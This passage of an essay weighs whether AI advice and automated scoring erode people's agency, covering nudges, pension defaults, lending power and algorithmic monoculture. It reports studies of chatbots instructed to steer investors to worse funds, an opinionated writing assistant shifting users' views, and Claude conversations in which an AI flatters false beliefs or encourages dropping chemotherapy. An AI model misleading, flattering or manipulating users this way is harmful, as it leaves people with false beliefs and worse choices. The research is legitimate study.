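Many people don't have the good doctor or patient financial planner that critics often compare AI advice with. For someone with $3,000 in savings and no adviser, the realistic alternatives to a chatbot are a guess, a relative's opinion, or leaving the money where it is. A chatbot could increase her agency by showing her options she had never heard of, even if it would reduce the agency of a well-advised person. This argument from access is strongest for advice that she can check or ignore. It gets weaker if institutions use cheap software as a reason to withdraw the people she could have talked to, because she would then have no other adviser to choose.

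Other people could decide for themselves but would rather not. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Cass Sunstein observes that many people want to leave health and retirement choices to an institution they trust, and might pay a good deal for the service. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein (2017) argues that making such people decide, even to protect them, is paternalistic because it overrides what they want, supposedly for their own good. By this reasoning, a hospital is paternalistic if it makes a frightened patient pick from five treatments after she has asked her doctor to pick.

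People's willingness to delegate seems to depend on who gets the decision. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025) ran a laboratory experiment in which people solved tasks and then chose whether their pay would depend on their own answer, a partner's answer, or a lottery that picked one of the two with equal probability. People preferred their own answer to the partner's, but not to the lottery. They may have disliked depending on a particular person more than losing control. Whether people see a chatbot as more like the partner or the lottery is an open question, and companies that give their assistants names and friendly voices may be making them seem more like the partner.

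### What patients say they want to decide

Surveys show that many patients want to be consulted about their care but prefer to leave the final decision to their doctor. In *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (2005), Wendy Levinson and colleagues reported on a survey of 2,765 US adults. Of the respondents, 96% wanted their doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor.

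The two answers are compatible. A patient can want her doctor to know that she dreads nausea more than an early death, and still want the doctor to choose. This is delegation in Dworkin's sense, with her values included. It also fits McDougall's demand that the patient's goal be considered before treatments are ranked.

The survey predates modern AI. Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, interviewed 21 patients from the cardiology and infectious disease clinics at the University Hospital of Basel, along with 21 professionals who work with medical AI. The interviewers asked for general impressions of AI and then described two imagined situations, one with a wearable device and one with software that supports a doctor's decisions. Patients tended to see AI as inevitable, and they doubted that they knew enough to take a meaningful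 part in care that used it. Some responded by relying on their doctors, and others by treating AI as something to accept or reject as a whole.

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues think these responses risk turning patients into passive recipients of care. The concern has some merit. A patient who defers because she assumes she could never understand is closer to giving up than to delegating, and in an interview she can sound like one who has thought about it and trusts her cardiologist. But the researchers acknowledge that their background in ethics, which makes patient empowerment vital to them, shaped how they read the interviews. Somebody with Sunstein's outlook might have concluded that several of these patients were reasonably declining decisions they didn't want to make. The sample was also small, and the interviews took place between March 2021 and May 2023, when few patients had used a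 chatbot for medical questions.

In British research, patients viewed AI positively but wanted a say in whether it was used and a way to contest its decisions. Most still expected the doctor to make the final decision. They seem to have cared more about keeping a veto than about making the choice themselves.

### Steering people toward better results

The argument from better results applies even when patients or savers haven't delegated their decisions. Its most influential version is libertarian paternalism, which Sunstein developed with the economist Richard Thaler. It steers people toward choices that should make their lives better but leaves them free to choose otherwise, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level but still sells cake.

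The main defense of nudging is that somebody always arranges the options. Sunstein, in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, argues that objecting to nudges as such is therefore pointless, though people can object to particular ones. A pension plan needs a rule for employees who ignore the enrollment form, and contributing nothing is as much a default as contributing 3% of pay. Sunstein is right that such a default is unavoidable, but that alone doesn't show that the designer should choose the option that does people the most good. The designer could instead choose the option most employees say they want, or the one that is easiest to leave.

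In *Brave new world*, Sunstein (2025) extends this to AI through "choice engines", which use some information about a person and their preferences to recommend what to choose. A car buyer might enter how far she drives and what she cares about, and get three cars marked Good, Better and Best, or a single car marked Best For You.

Sunstein wants choice engines to correct for missing information and behavioral bias. He is most interested in present bias, which makes people give too little weight to their own future. He cites research in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted to today's value, as equal to only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. At those rates, a buyer would turn down a car that cost $500 more but saved $1,000 in fuel. A choice engine could show both figures and recommend the car that costs less over its lifetime.

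How paternalistic the engine is depends on what it does when the person disagrees. In Sunstein's example of a retirement plan, an engine that only provides a menu of suitable funds may not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles in front of bad funds, such as warnings, extra clicks and "are you sure?" prompts. A highly paternalistic one blocks every plan except the one it recommends, or makes the others very hard to reach. All three could use the same predictions, but only the last clearly takes away options.

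Sunstein prefers AI to ordinary nudges because people differ, and an average benefit can hide harm to some of them. He cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it, so the labels may mostly change the meals of people who didn't need to change them. A personalized "choice engine" could in principle leave the first group alone and help the second. But Sunstein warns that self-interested companies might use choice engines to exploit biases, for example by enrolling workers in funds with high fees, and he calls for legal safeguards. Even well-meant choice engines are the "hypernudges" that worry Karen Yeung, and a customer who sees only the recommendation may have trouble telling whether the system was designed to help or exploit him.

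### The evidence from automatic enrollment

Automatic pension enrollment is the best-studied case in finance of steering people for their own good. It doesn't need AI, but the case that AI choice engines will make people richer relies on the same mechanism.

*The Power of Suggestion*, the classic 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, compared employees hired before and after a large US company introduced automatic enrollment in its 401(k), a workplace retirement plan. From April 1998, the company enrolled new employees unless they opted out. By default, they contributed 3% of their pay to a money market fund, which is safe but earns little. Employees hired in the year before the change had to sign up to join. In the summer of 1999, 86% of those hired under automatic enrollment were in the plan, against 49% of those hired the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer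 to join.

The same study contains the most awkward finding for the results view. About three in five of the automatically enrolled participants kept the default of contributing exactly 3% of pay to the money market fund, a combination almost nobody in the earlier group had chosen. The company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of pay, so an employee on $40,000 who stayed at 3% could miss $600 a year in matching money. Some of these employees would probably have signed up at 6% if the company had left them alone, although the default also brought in people who would have saved nothing.

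Madrian and Shea suggested that some employees kept their retirement plan's default because they mistook it for advice. An AI system that knew each employee's age and pay could set a better default. Reuter, an economist at Boston College, lists customized defaults among possible improvements to US retirement plans. But a personal default would look even more like advice, so employees might examine it less.

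Later studies found smaller gains in savings than the early ones had suggested. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 employees at nine companies who were hired in the year after their employer introduced automatic policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. The companies introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. Extrapolating from first-year behavior, as early research did, would have put the average gain at 2.6% of income. Tracking savings over the long run reduced the estimate to 0.6%. On a salary of $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

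Much of the difference came from what employees did later. Those without automatic enrollment raised their contributions and partly caught up. Many others left their jobs before they were entitled to the employer's full contribution, and people who left took out 42% of their balances in cash. Fewer employees accepted automatic increases than the designers had hoped, with only 43% accepting the first one across 21 plans. Nine companies are a small sample, and Choi and colleagues caution that a larger one might give a different figure. But Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in more than 100 US plans and a British survey. The gains were large after 12 months and modest after 36, though automatic enrollment made savings considerably more equal.

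Automatic enrollment can increase employees' debt as well as their savings. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt* studied its introduction at about 160,000 small British employers, to which the authorities had randomly assigned starting dates. For each month after enrollment, the average employee's pension grew by £33 to £39 and their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans, grew by £7. The new debt therefore offset about a fifth of the pension gain, and it often carried much higher interest than a pension earns.

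All this weakens the argument from results, but it should also reassure people who fear that defaults take control of workers. Choukhmane's model explains the observed behavior if switching away from a default feels like losing about $250, far less than earlier estimates. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan with an unusually high default and found that three quarters of employees had opted out after a year. People leave a default that costs them a lot each month, but they tend to stay with one that is only slightly wrong, so a poor default can cost them money for years without anyone complaining.

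### A better result that took no choice away

Medicine has stronger evidence that AI improves results. A Swedish trial, reported by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, software scored the scans for risk, two radiologists read the highest-scoring ones, and one read the rest. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

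The trial was large and randomized, and its result matters to patients. Someone who cares more about results than about who decides can fairly ask why a woman should prefer a less accurate reading for the sake of human judgment, and probably very few women would.

But the trial doesn't show how much a choice is worth, because the women never had one at this step. They were not going to read their own scans, and whether a shadow is a tumor doesn't depend on what they value. Radiologists also remained in charge of the reading. The women choose whether to attend screening and what to do if the doctors find something. Those choices do depend on their values, because screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and women differ in how willing they are to risk unnecessary treatment. The trial measured detection, and it did not show that the women in the AI group lived longer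 or were happier with what followed. It supports using AI to help read scans, but not to choose between surgery and watchful waiting.

### Better by whose measure?

The mammogram readers had the same goal as every woman they served. But in most financial and medical decisions people want different things, so calling a result better requires choosing a measure. In a summary of an earlier version of his study, Choukhmane concludes that automatic enrollment improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution. A policymaker with other values could reach a different conclusion from the same numbers.

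Whether a default helps an individual also depends on the measure used. Suppose an employee gets no matching contribution and owes money on a credit card that charges 24% a year. If a default puts $1,200 of her pay into a retirement fund that earns 5%, she gains $60 in the first year, but using that money to pay down the card would have saved her $288 in interest. The default increases her retirement savings but leaves her with a lower net worth than if she had paid down the card.

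Sunstein can reply that a good choice engine would ask about the card. Cases are harder when the engine has all the facts and the person still disagrees with it. A man of fifty whose father and brothers died before sixty may want to spend his money now, and an engine that checks for present bias could easily classify his wish as a mistake. Sunstein admits that calling such wishes mistakes depends on the philosophical judgment that a person should care about all the stages of his life as parts of one life. He accepts that judgment, and most people probably would. But an engine that applied it to a particular customer would have to distinguish the wishes that were his from those that were errors, so the results view faces the authenticity problem here. Letting the customer overrule the engine, as Sunstein mostly recommends, avoids the worst of that problem.

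### Decisions that matter because one made them

A last objection to both views is that some decisions may be valuable partly because the person made them. Raz builds this into his theory with the independence condition. He calls autonomous people "part creators of their own moral world" because their choices of projects and relationships partly settle what is worthwhile for them. If he is right, an algorithm that correctly predicted which career a student would enjoy most could still leave her worse off by choosing it for her, because commitment to a career comes partly from having picked it.

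In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can respect freedom of choice. He draws on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended that freedom largely because people know their own situations best. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* answers that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works". If AI knows people's biases and future wishes better than they do, that argument no longer protects their freedom. But Mill also defended freedom on other grounds. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who always clicks the "Best For You" option, and is always satisfied, gets no practice working out what she wants.

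This argument is much more plausible for some decisions than for others. Few people develop their character by comparing index funds, and the hours they save by delegating may go into choices they care about more. But a patient deciding whether to have another round of chemotherapy may find out what she values only by having to choose. Even then, she can leave the survival estimates to the software and the explanation to her doctor, and decide for herself how much time at home she would give up for a longer life. Or, like about half of the Americans in Levinson's survey, she can tell the doctor what matters to her and ask the doctor to choose.

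## The case that the loss is one of power against lenders and insurers

The nurse who wanted a car loan had no decision to hand over, unlike a patient who asks her doctor to choose. She may know what she wants and reason well about it, and still not get the loan. People who see institutional power as the real issue therefore think that hidden values and present bias are the wrong things to study in her case. On this view, AI matters because it can change how accountable the lender is to her.

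A policyholder has a stronger claim than a loan applicant because she has paid premiums in return for a promise of coverage. If her insurer refuses to pay for an operation, she can say that it owes her the money. But like the applicant, she didn't make the decision herself.

### Living at someone else's discretion

The philosopher Philip Pettit supplied much of the theory behind this view in his book *Republicanism* (1997). He defines freedom as non-domination, whereas many people think of it as the absence of interference. Non-domination means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's choices, whether or not they use it. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of those it affects. A slave with a kind master may go for years without an order or a beating, but he is unfree because the kindness could end at any time.

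Suppose two lenders approve the nurse's loan on the same terms. The first can change its model overnight and never has to explain a refusal, while the second must give accurate reasons and accept correction from an outside reviewer. On Pettit's view, the nurse is freer with the second lender because it has to answer for its decisions, even though the result is the same.

One objection is that a lender who refuses a loan only declines to help and doesn't interfere with anyone. Pettit allows that context can change this, and he counts it as interference when a pharmacist exploits a patient's urgent need by selling a medicine only on extortionate terms. An insurer that withholds a cancer drug looks fairly similar to the pharmacist, but a lender that turns down a car loan looks much less so, especially if the nurse can go to another lender.

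In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) applies related ideas to AI. He uses the term "automatic authorities" for computer systems used to exercise power over people by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. Examples include systems that set insurance prices and decide on loans. He measures power by its degree (how much it can do to someone), its scope (how much of their life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same power-holder).

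In one of his examples, a borrower misses a payment on a car lease and the car automatically stops working until she pays. Previously, the bank would have had to go through debt collection, which was slow and often failed. The terms of the lease could be the same, but the bank now has more power over her. The old delay also gave a borrower time to explain, for example, that her employer had paid her late.

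Lazar argues that power needs justifying in three respects: what it is for, how its holder uses it and who holds it. An accurate credit model might do well on "what", since lenders have good reason to avoid loans that borrowers can't repay. The "how" standard also requires consistency, understandable reasons and a way to contest the decision. "Who" is harder to apply, because a lender presumably has the authority to decide what to do with its own money. But Lazar thinks the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them. On that view, a company whose credit scores nearly every lender uses needs much more authorization from the public than one small lender does.

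*Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, a chapter of Rubel, Castro and Pham's book *Algorithms & Autonomy*, also connects automated decisions to political legitimacy. The book's general test is whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse the principles behind it. This depends partly on how reliable the system is, how much is at stake, and whether it holds people responsible for things they could not control. The nurse could probably endorse a score that counts her missed payments, but not one that counts her neighbors'.

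### Planning a life around an unknown rule

The harm can begin years before anyone applies. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) describes a hypothetical system, GOV-1, that selects people for government jobs from a questionnaire. It is fair, it chooses better than any human committee, and rejected applicants can ask for a review without AI. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad, so she can't sensibly compare that career with her other plans.

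The same problem arises for a couple who hope to buy a house in five years and don't know whether closing an old credit card will help or hurt them. Recourse usually becomes an issue after a refusal, but Vaassen is also concerned with the years before it, when people could still prepare.

Vaassen argues that an applicant needs to know which changes in her circumstances would reliably change the result, but he does not ask for a full account of the software. It would be true but useless to tell her that her application activated node 64879508. A list of the smallest changes that would have secured a mortgage might not help either, because some families would find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another ZIP code. *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems* accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle but argues that it may sometimes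 be justified. That is plausible for a fraud check, which would stop working if everyone knew the rules, but less so for a mortgage score that people are supposed to improve.

### Due process when the rule is in the code

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron described a similar problem in government. Due process requires an agency to tell people what it intends to do to them and to give them a chance to be heard. Citron argued that automated benefits systems weakened both protections. People who receive no clear reason don't know what to dispute. At a hearing, the officer may assume that the computer is right. Programmers may also have changed the rules by accident when coding them, as happened in Colorado's benefits system. Neither that system nor the one in Texas recorded the facts and rules behind each decision.

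US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Citron also noticed that doing this one case at a time can miss an error that a machine repeats in every case. Suppose an expert would charge $200,000 to find a fault in the code that has cost each claimant $500. No single hearing could justify the expense, but if the fault affected 1,000 people, they lost $500,000 between them, and the investigation would have been well worth it.

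Her argument was about public agencies, and constitutional due process does not generally bind private lenders. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, nevertheless proposed similar safeguards for scoring systems, under which regulators could test the systems and people could challenge scores that misclassify them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that even a correct decision looks arbitrary if nobody can give a comprehensible reason for it. Legal requirements for lenders and insurers vary, but the moral case for giving reasons applies to private companies as well as public agencies.

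### Five lenders and one score

When many institutions rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones, as the nurse's other lenders might, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose 10,000 people each apply to five lenders, and every lender refuses 40% of them. If the refusals are independent, the share refused by all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, which is 102 people. If all five lenders use the same score and cut-off, they refuse the same 4,000 people. Each lender is as strict as before, and applicants still get three offers on average, but 6,000 people now get five offers each and the rest get none. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes this as a severe bottleneck, because one judgment can close off many paths at once.

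The 1% figure is too optimistic because it assumes that lenders have no shared information about who can repay. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the applicants can't afford a loan and every lender correctly refuses them, while each lender wrongly refuses a quarter of the other 8,000. Each lender still refuses 40% overall. If their mistakes are independent, about 2,008 people are refused everywhere, and only eight of them could have repaid. With a shared score, 4,000 people are refused everywhere, including 2,000 who could have repaid. Monoculture therefore does the most harm to people whom the score gets wrong.

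Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that calculations like these assume lenders will make more loans when they use different algorithms. In the first example, 9,898 people could borrow from at least one lender when the lenders judged independently, compared with 6,000 under the shared score. If the lenders had only enough money for 6,000 borrowers, 4,000 people would miss out either way, and monoculture would change only which people they were. Five independent lenders would each have to refuse about 83% of applicants to leave 4,000 people without a loan.

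This is a good objection for jobs, which Hedden and Raghavan mainly discuss, because a firm with one vacancy hires one person. They extend it to lending, arguing that creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend. But a bank that finds more customers likely to repay can often raise more money, so the number of loans is less fixed than the number of jobs. The effect on exclusion probably lies between the two calculations.

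A shared score can also help applicants. In the market model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), a common algorithm matches more people with their first choice. In lending, this would mean a borrower with five offers could take the cheapest. A common algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who have time to send many applications, which might help a nurse who works nights. If the lenders explained the score, she would also have only one set of rules to learn.

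Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can make firms' decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each firm, because separate judgments bring in more information. Hedden and Raghavan reply that one algorithm could combine all the separate judgments. In their hiring simulations, this combined algorithm did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They admit that building the combined algorithm may not be practical. A shared lending model's mistakes can also go unnoticed, because people who never get a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it.

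*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested algorithms on standard fairness datasets and found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, generally with larger effects on individuals than on groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Toups and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that some people got a wrong result from every system available. These studies show that different systems' errors can coincide, but they did not follow real borrowers from one lender to the next, so they don't show how many people a shared credit score keeps from borrowing.

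### From one refusal to a whole society

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry about power to entire societies. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work and taxes. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people without wages would have less money to influence them with. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape politics and culture, which would make the change harder to resist. They think this could end with humanity permanently losing control of its future, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

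A lender that replaces its staff and stops explaining refusals might be a very small example. But the argument is weakest where it moves from some people losing power to everyone losing it. When the nurse loses influence over her lender, its managers and owners gain it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly objects that if AI systems do what their owners want, people will still own the companies and collect the profits, so power is more likely to end up with a few people than with no one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) adds that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the resistance that might stop it.

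Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to overcome much of that resistance, because institutions that keep people involved would lose to those that don't. That is possible, but evidence about loans can't establish it. Critics also expect people to respond to problems as they appear, but someone has to notice them first. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that almost none acknowledged the risk of power concentrating among those who control advanced AI, though companies may discuss it in private.

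### Was the loan officer any better?

Loan officers and claims staff could be opaque and biased too. An officer could refuse the nurse on a hunch and attribute the decision to experience, and she had no way to examine his reasoning. Vaassen accepts that the same standard should apply to people and machines. The nurse doesn't need to know how the officer's brain works, but an officer who won't say what would change his mind also makes it harder for her to plan.

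There is good evidence of bias in human lending. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected financial details that earlier data on mortgage refusals had left out. These details explained much of the gap in refusal rates between white applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants, but a substantial gap remained among applicants with similar finances.

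Automated scoring seems to have widened access to mortgages. In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) compared human underwriters with the software of Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders. The software predicted defaults more accurately and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served poorly. The data came from Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result. The result is still believable, because a lender that can tell risky borrowers from safe ones has less need to reject everyone who looks doubtful.

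Later evidence is more mixed. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk. Online lenders that relied on algorithms had smaller gaps on one major type of government-backed loan and similar gaps on another. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from a switch from older statistical models to machine learning. Replacing a loan officer with a simple score may therefore help people whom a more complex model would help less.

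This evidence makes it hard to argue that borrowers were better off when people made the decisions. If scoring gets the nurse a loan that an officer would have refused, it gives her an option she didn't have, even if she understands the decision no better. Lazar would answer that a good result satisfies only his "what" standard, and that she should still get reasons and a way to object. Lenders could provide both without giving up scoring. A regulator can also run thousands of test applications through a model, which it can't do with a loan officer. Hedden and Raghavan think that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to find, but the regulator needs access to the model first. When loan officers made the decisions, the nurse could at least tell one about her new job, and try another if he didn't listen.

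## Does advice from AI change what people believe, value and do?

A nurse who has been refused a car loan may ask a chatbot what to do next. No institution makes that decision for her, and she can ignore the answer, so she would lose agency only if the advice left her with a false belief, a value that isn't hers or a plan she wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

Advice that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, so influence alone is not a harm. Studies need to test whether people were right to follow the advice and whether they could tell if they should.

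### Most people say they follow it

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a randomized trial with 2,302 UK residents. Each person talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. By actual topic of conversation, the figure was 73.0% for health and 64.8% for careers. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

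These figures overstate the chatbot's influence. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, so discussing a real problem added only about 16 percentage points. The answers were also self-reported, and "I followed the advice" can mean anything from changing jobs to going for a walk.

The trial is mildly disappointing for people who care most about results, because participants who got advice on a problem ended up with no better well-being than those who chatted about hobbies. But well-being after three weeks is a crude measure. Someone who finally has a mole checked may gain years of life without feeling any happier that month. The participants also had more protection than the public does, because software screened every message and replaced any that looked harmful. A later review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the messages GPT-4o generated.

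The researchers had told everyone in the trial that the advice came from AI and that they should treat it with caution, so a defender of delegation could say that these people knew what they were doing. The trial can't distinguish people who weighed the advice from people who simply obeyed it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when its justification was bad, which suggests that they weighed it at least to some extent.

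The advice may also be better than what people would otherwise get. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI answers with the most popular human answers on the discussion site Reddit, and ranked the AI answers higher overall. Reddit is a realistic alternative to AI for someone without a doctor or adviser. But the study did not track what happened to people who acted on the answers.

### One chatbot and two index funds

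It is easier to check whether advice was good when it is about money. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an online experiment designed so that every investor had a right answer. Participants decided how much to put into a savings plan each period and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value.

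Suppose provider A takes $1 from each payment and 6% of the final balance, while provider B takes $3 and 2%. Someone who pays in $100 a month keeps $93.06 of each payment with A (99 × 0.94) and $95.06 with B (97 × 0.98). Market returns then multiply both amounts by the same factor, so B is better whether shares rise or fall. For monthly payments below $50, A is better. The better choice doesn't depend on the investor's attitude to risk, but few people would see it at a glance.

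Some participants chose alone, while others could talk to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. The share of investors who chose correctly rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better provider and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

The gain is good evidence that AI advice can improve people's own choices, and supports the argument from access. The loss supports the view that the real issue is institutional power, because investors' results depended on what somebody else had told the chatbot to do. If both kinds of chatbot were equally common and an investor couldn't tell them apart, consulting one would lower her chance of choosing correctly by about three percentage points.

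Disclosure didn't protect investors either. In one version of the experiment, the chatbot came from the investor's bank, and investors learned that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. They followed the chatbot's advice just as readily. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues with a similar result: telling shoppers about sponsorship did not significantly reduce a chatbot's power to sell sponsored products. This is a problem for the delegation view, which relies on people knowing whom they are trusting, because the investors knew about the conflict of interest and still didn't correct for it.

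Human advisers who earned a commission also steered people, but less effectively. The share of correct choices was 9.9 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with these advisers when both promoted the better fund, and 13.6 points lower when both promoted the worse one. Most of the advisers were ordinary participants. Those who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but did not match it. Di Nucci's comparison with human advisers therefore still holds in that both did the same kind of wrong, though the chatbot did more of it. A short text chat may suit a chatbot better than it suits an adviser who has known a client for years.

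The chatbot changed investors' beliefs about how to make money but didn't change what they valued. They presumably wanted more money both before and after the experiment.

Ordinary chatbots aren't usually instructed to sell a particular fund, but they can still give poor advice. Greubel and colleagues cite work by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), who found that AI financial advisers may recommend unsuitable investments when they fail to find out what a client wants, for example because the client's preferences conflict. They also cite a 2026 study by Choukhmane and colleagues, in which following AI advice could bring households closer to standard recommendations for saving over a lifetime, depending partly on what people asked. For example, someone who asks only which fund to buy may not be told to pay off her credit card first.

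### Opinions, habits and personal tailoring

The people who think AI displaces choice worry more about values than about fees. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing that worry. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote with an AI assistant configured to favor one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant's slant affected the opinions in the posts. It also shifted the writers' own answers in a later survey.

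This experiment supports the displacement view more directly than the fund experiment does, because the assistant had no correct answer to reveal and the writers had asked for help with a text, not an opinion. A patient who lets software finish her sentences in an email about what she wants from treatment might be open to the same influence. But an opinion about social media is shallower than a wish to die at home, and the survey came right after the writing. The experiment doesn't show values drifting over years, and neither does the one on medical images that Buijsman and colleagues discuss, in which people repeated an AI system's errors after losing access to it.

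Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed people for longer, though still only for five days. Each day, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes getting relationship advice from a chatbot. One version had no information about them, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a questionnaire. How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. They also found that taking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek advice from other people, which matters for relational autonomy.

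Karen Yeung's worry about hypernudges depends on personal tailoring being "highly potent". The effects measured so far are mostly more modest. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study of political persuasion in which tailoring had a small effect compared with the choice of model and rhetorical strategy, but they also cite one in which messages matched to people's personalities were significantly more persuasive. None of these systems kept adjusting to each person's reactions, as a hypernudge would, so hypernudges could still be more potent.

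### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Experiments can show that AI is able to mislead people, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, value judgments are not authentically their own, or actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these:

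- **Reality distortion potential** arises when the AI could leave a user with false beliefs. In an example from the researchers' guidelines, a user wants to invest his life savings because he thinks the phases of the moon predict the price of Bitcoin, and the AI praises his accuracy.
- **Value judgment distortion potential** arises when a user hands moral judgments to the AI. In one example, a student who wants to study art asks about her parents' objections, and the AI tells her flatly that they are right and she should choose engineering.
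- **Action distortion potential** arises when a user hands over decisions or actions that depend on values, such as sending a partner a message that the AI wrote.

A small AI model first discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check on 50 conversations, it gave the same rating as a human 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. The small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure, so the results probably miss some cases.

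The table combines figures from Sharma and colleagues and an Anthropic summary. The last column counts conversations in which users showed signs that the distortion had actually happened.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
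| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

Cases that the guidelines class as "moderate" can still be alarming, such as an AI repeatedly encouraging a patient with stage 3 cancer to replace chemotherapy with coffee enemas and vitamin C.

Rates varied a good deal by topic and were highest for relationships. Anthropic found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 5.6% of conversations about health and wellness, against about 1.2% for business and finance. But business and finance made up about 26% of all conversations and health less than 8%, so the gap in the number of such conversations is much smaller. Out of every 100,000 conversations, roughly 310 would be about business and finance and at most 450 about health. The business and finance category presumably also includes many routine work tasks, so the rate among people asking about their own savings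 could well be higher than 1.2%.

### What "potential" leaves open

The researchers acknowledge that even an ordinary visit to the doctor has disempowerment potential, because the doctor controls the prescription and shapes what the patient understands about her illness. The patient loses something only if the doctor doesn't do what she considers best for herself. Many of the health conversations counted in the 5.6% may therefore have served people well.

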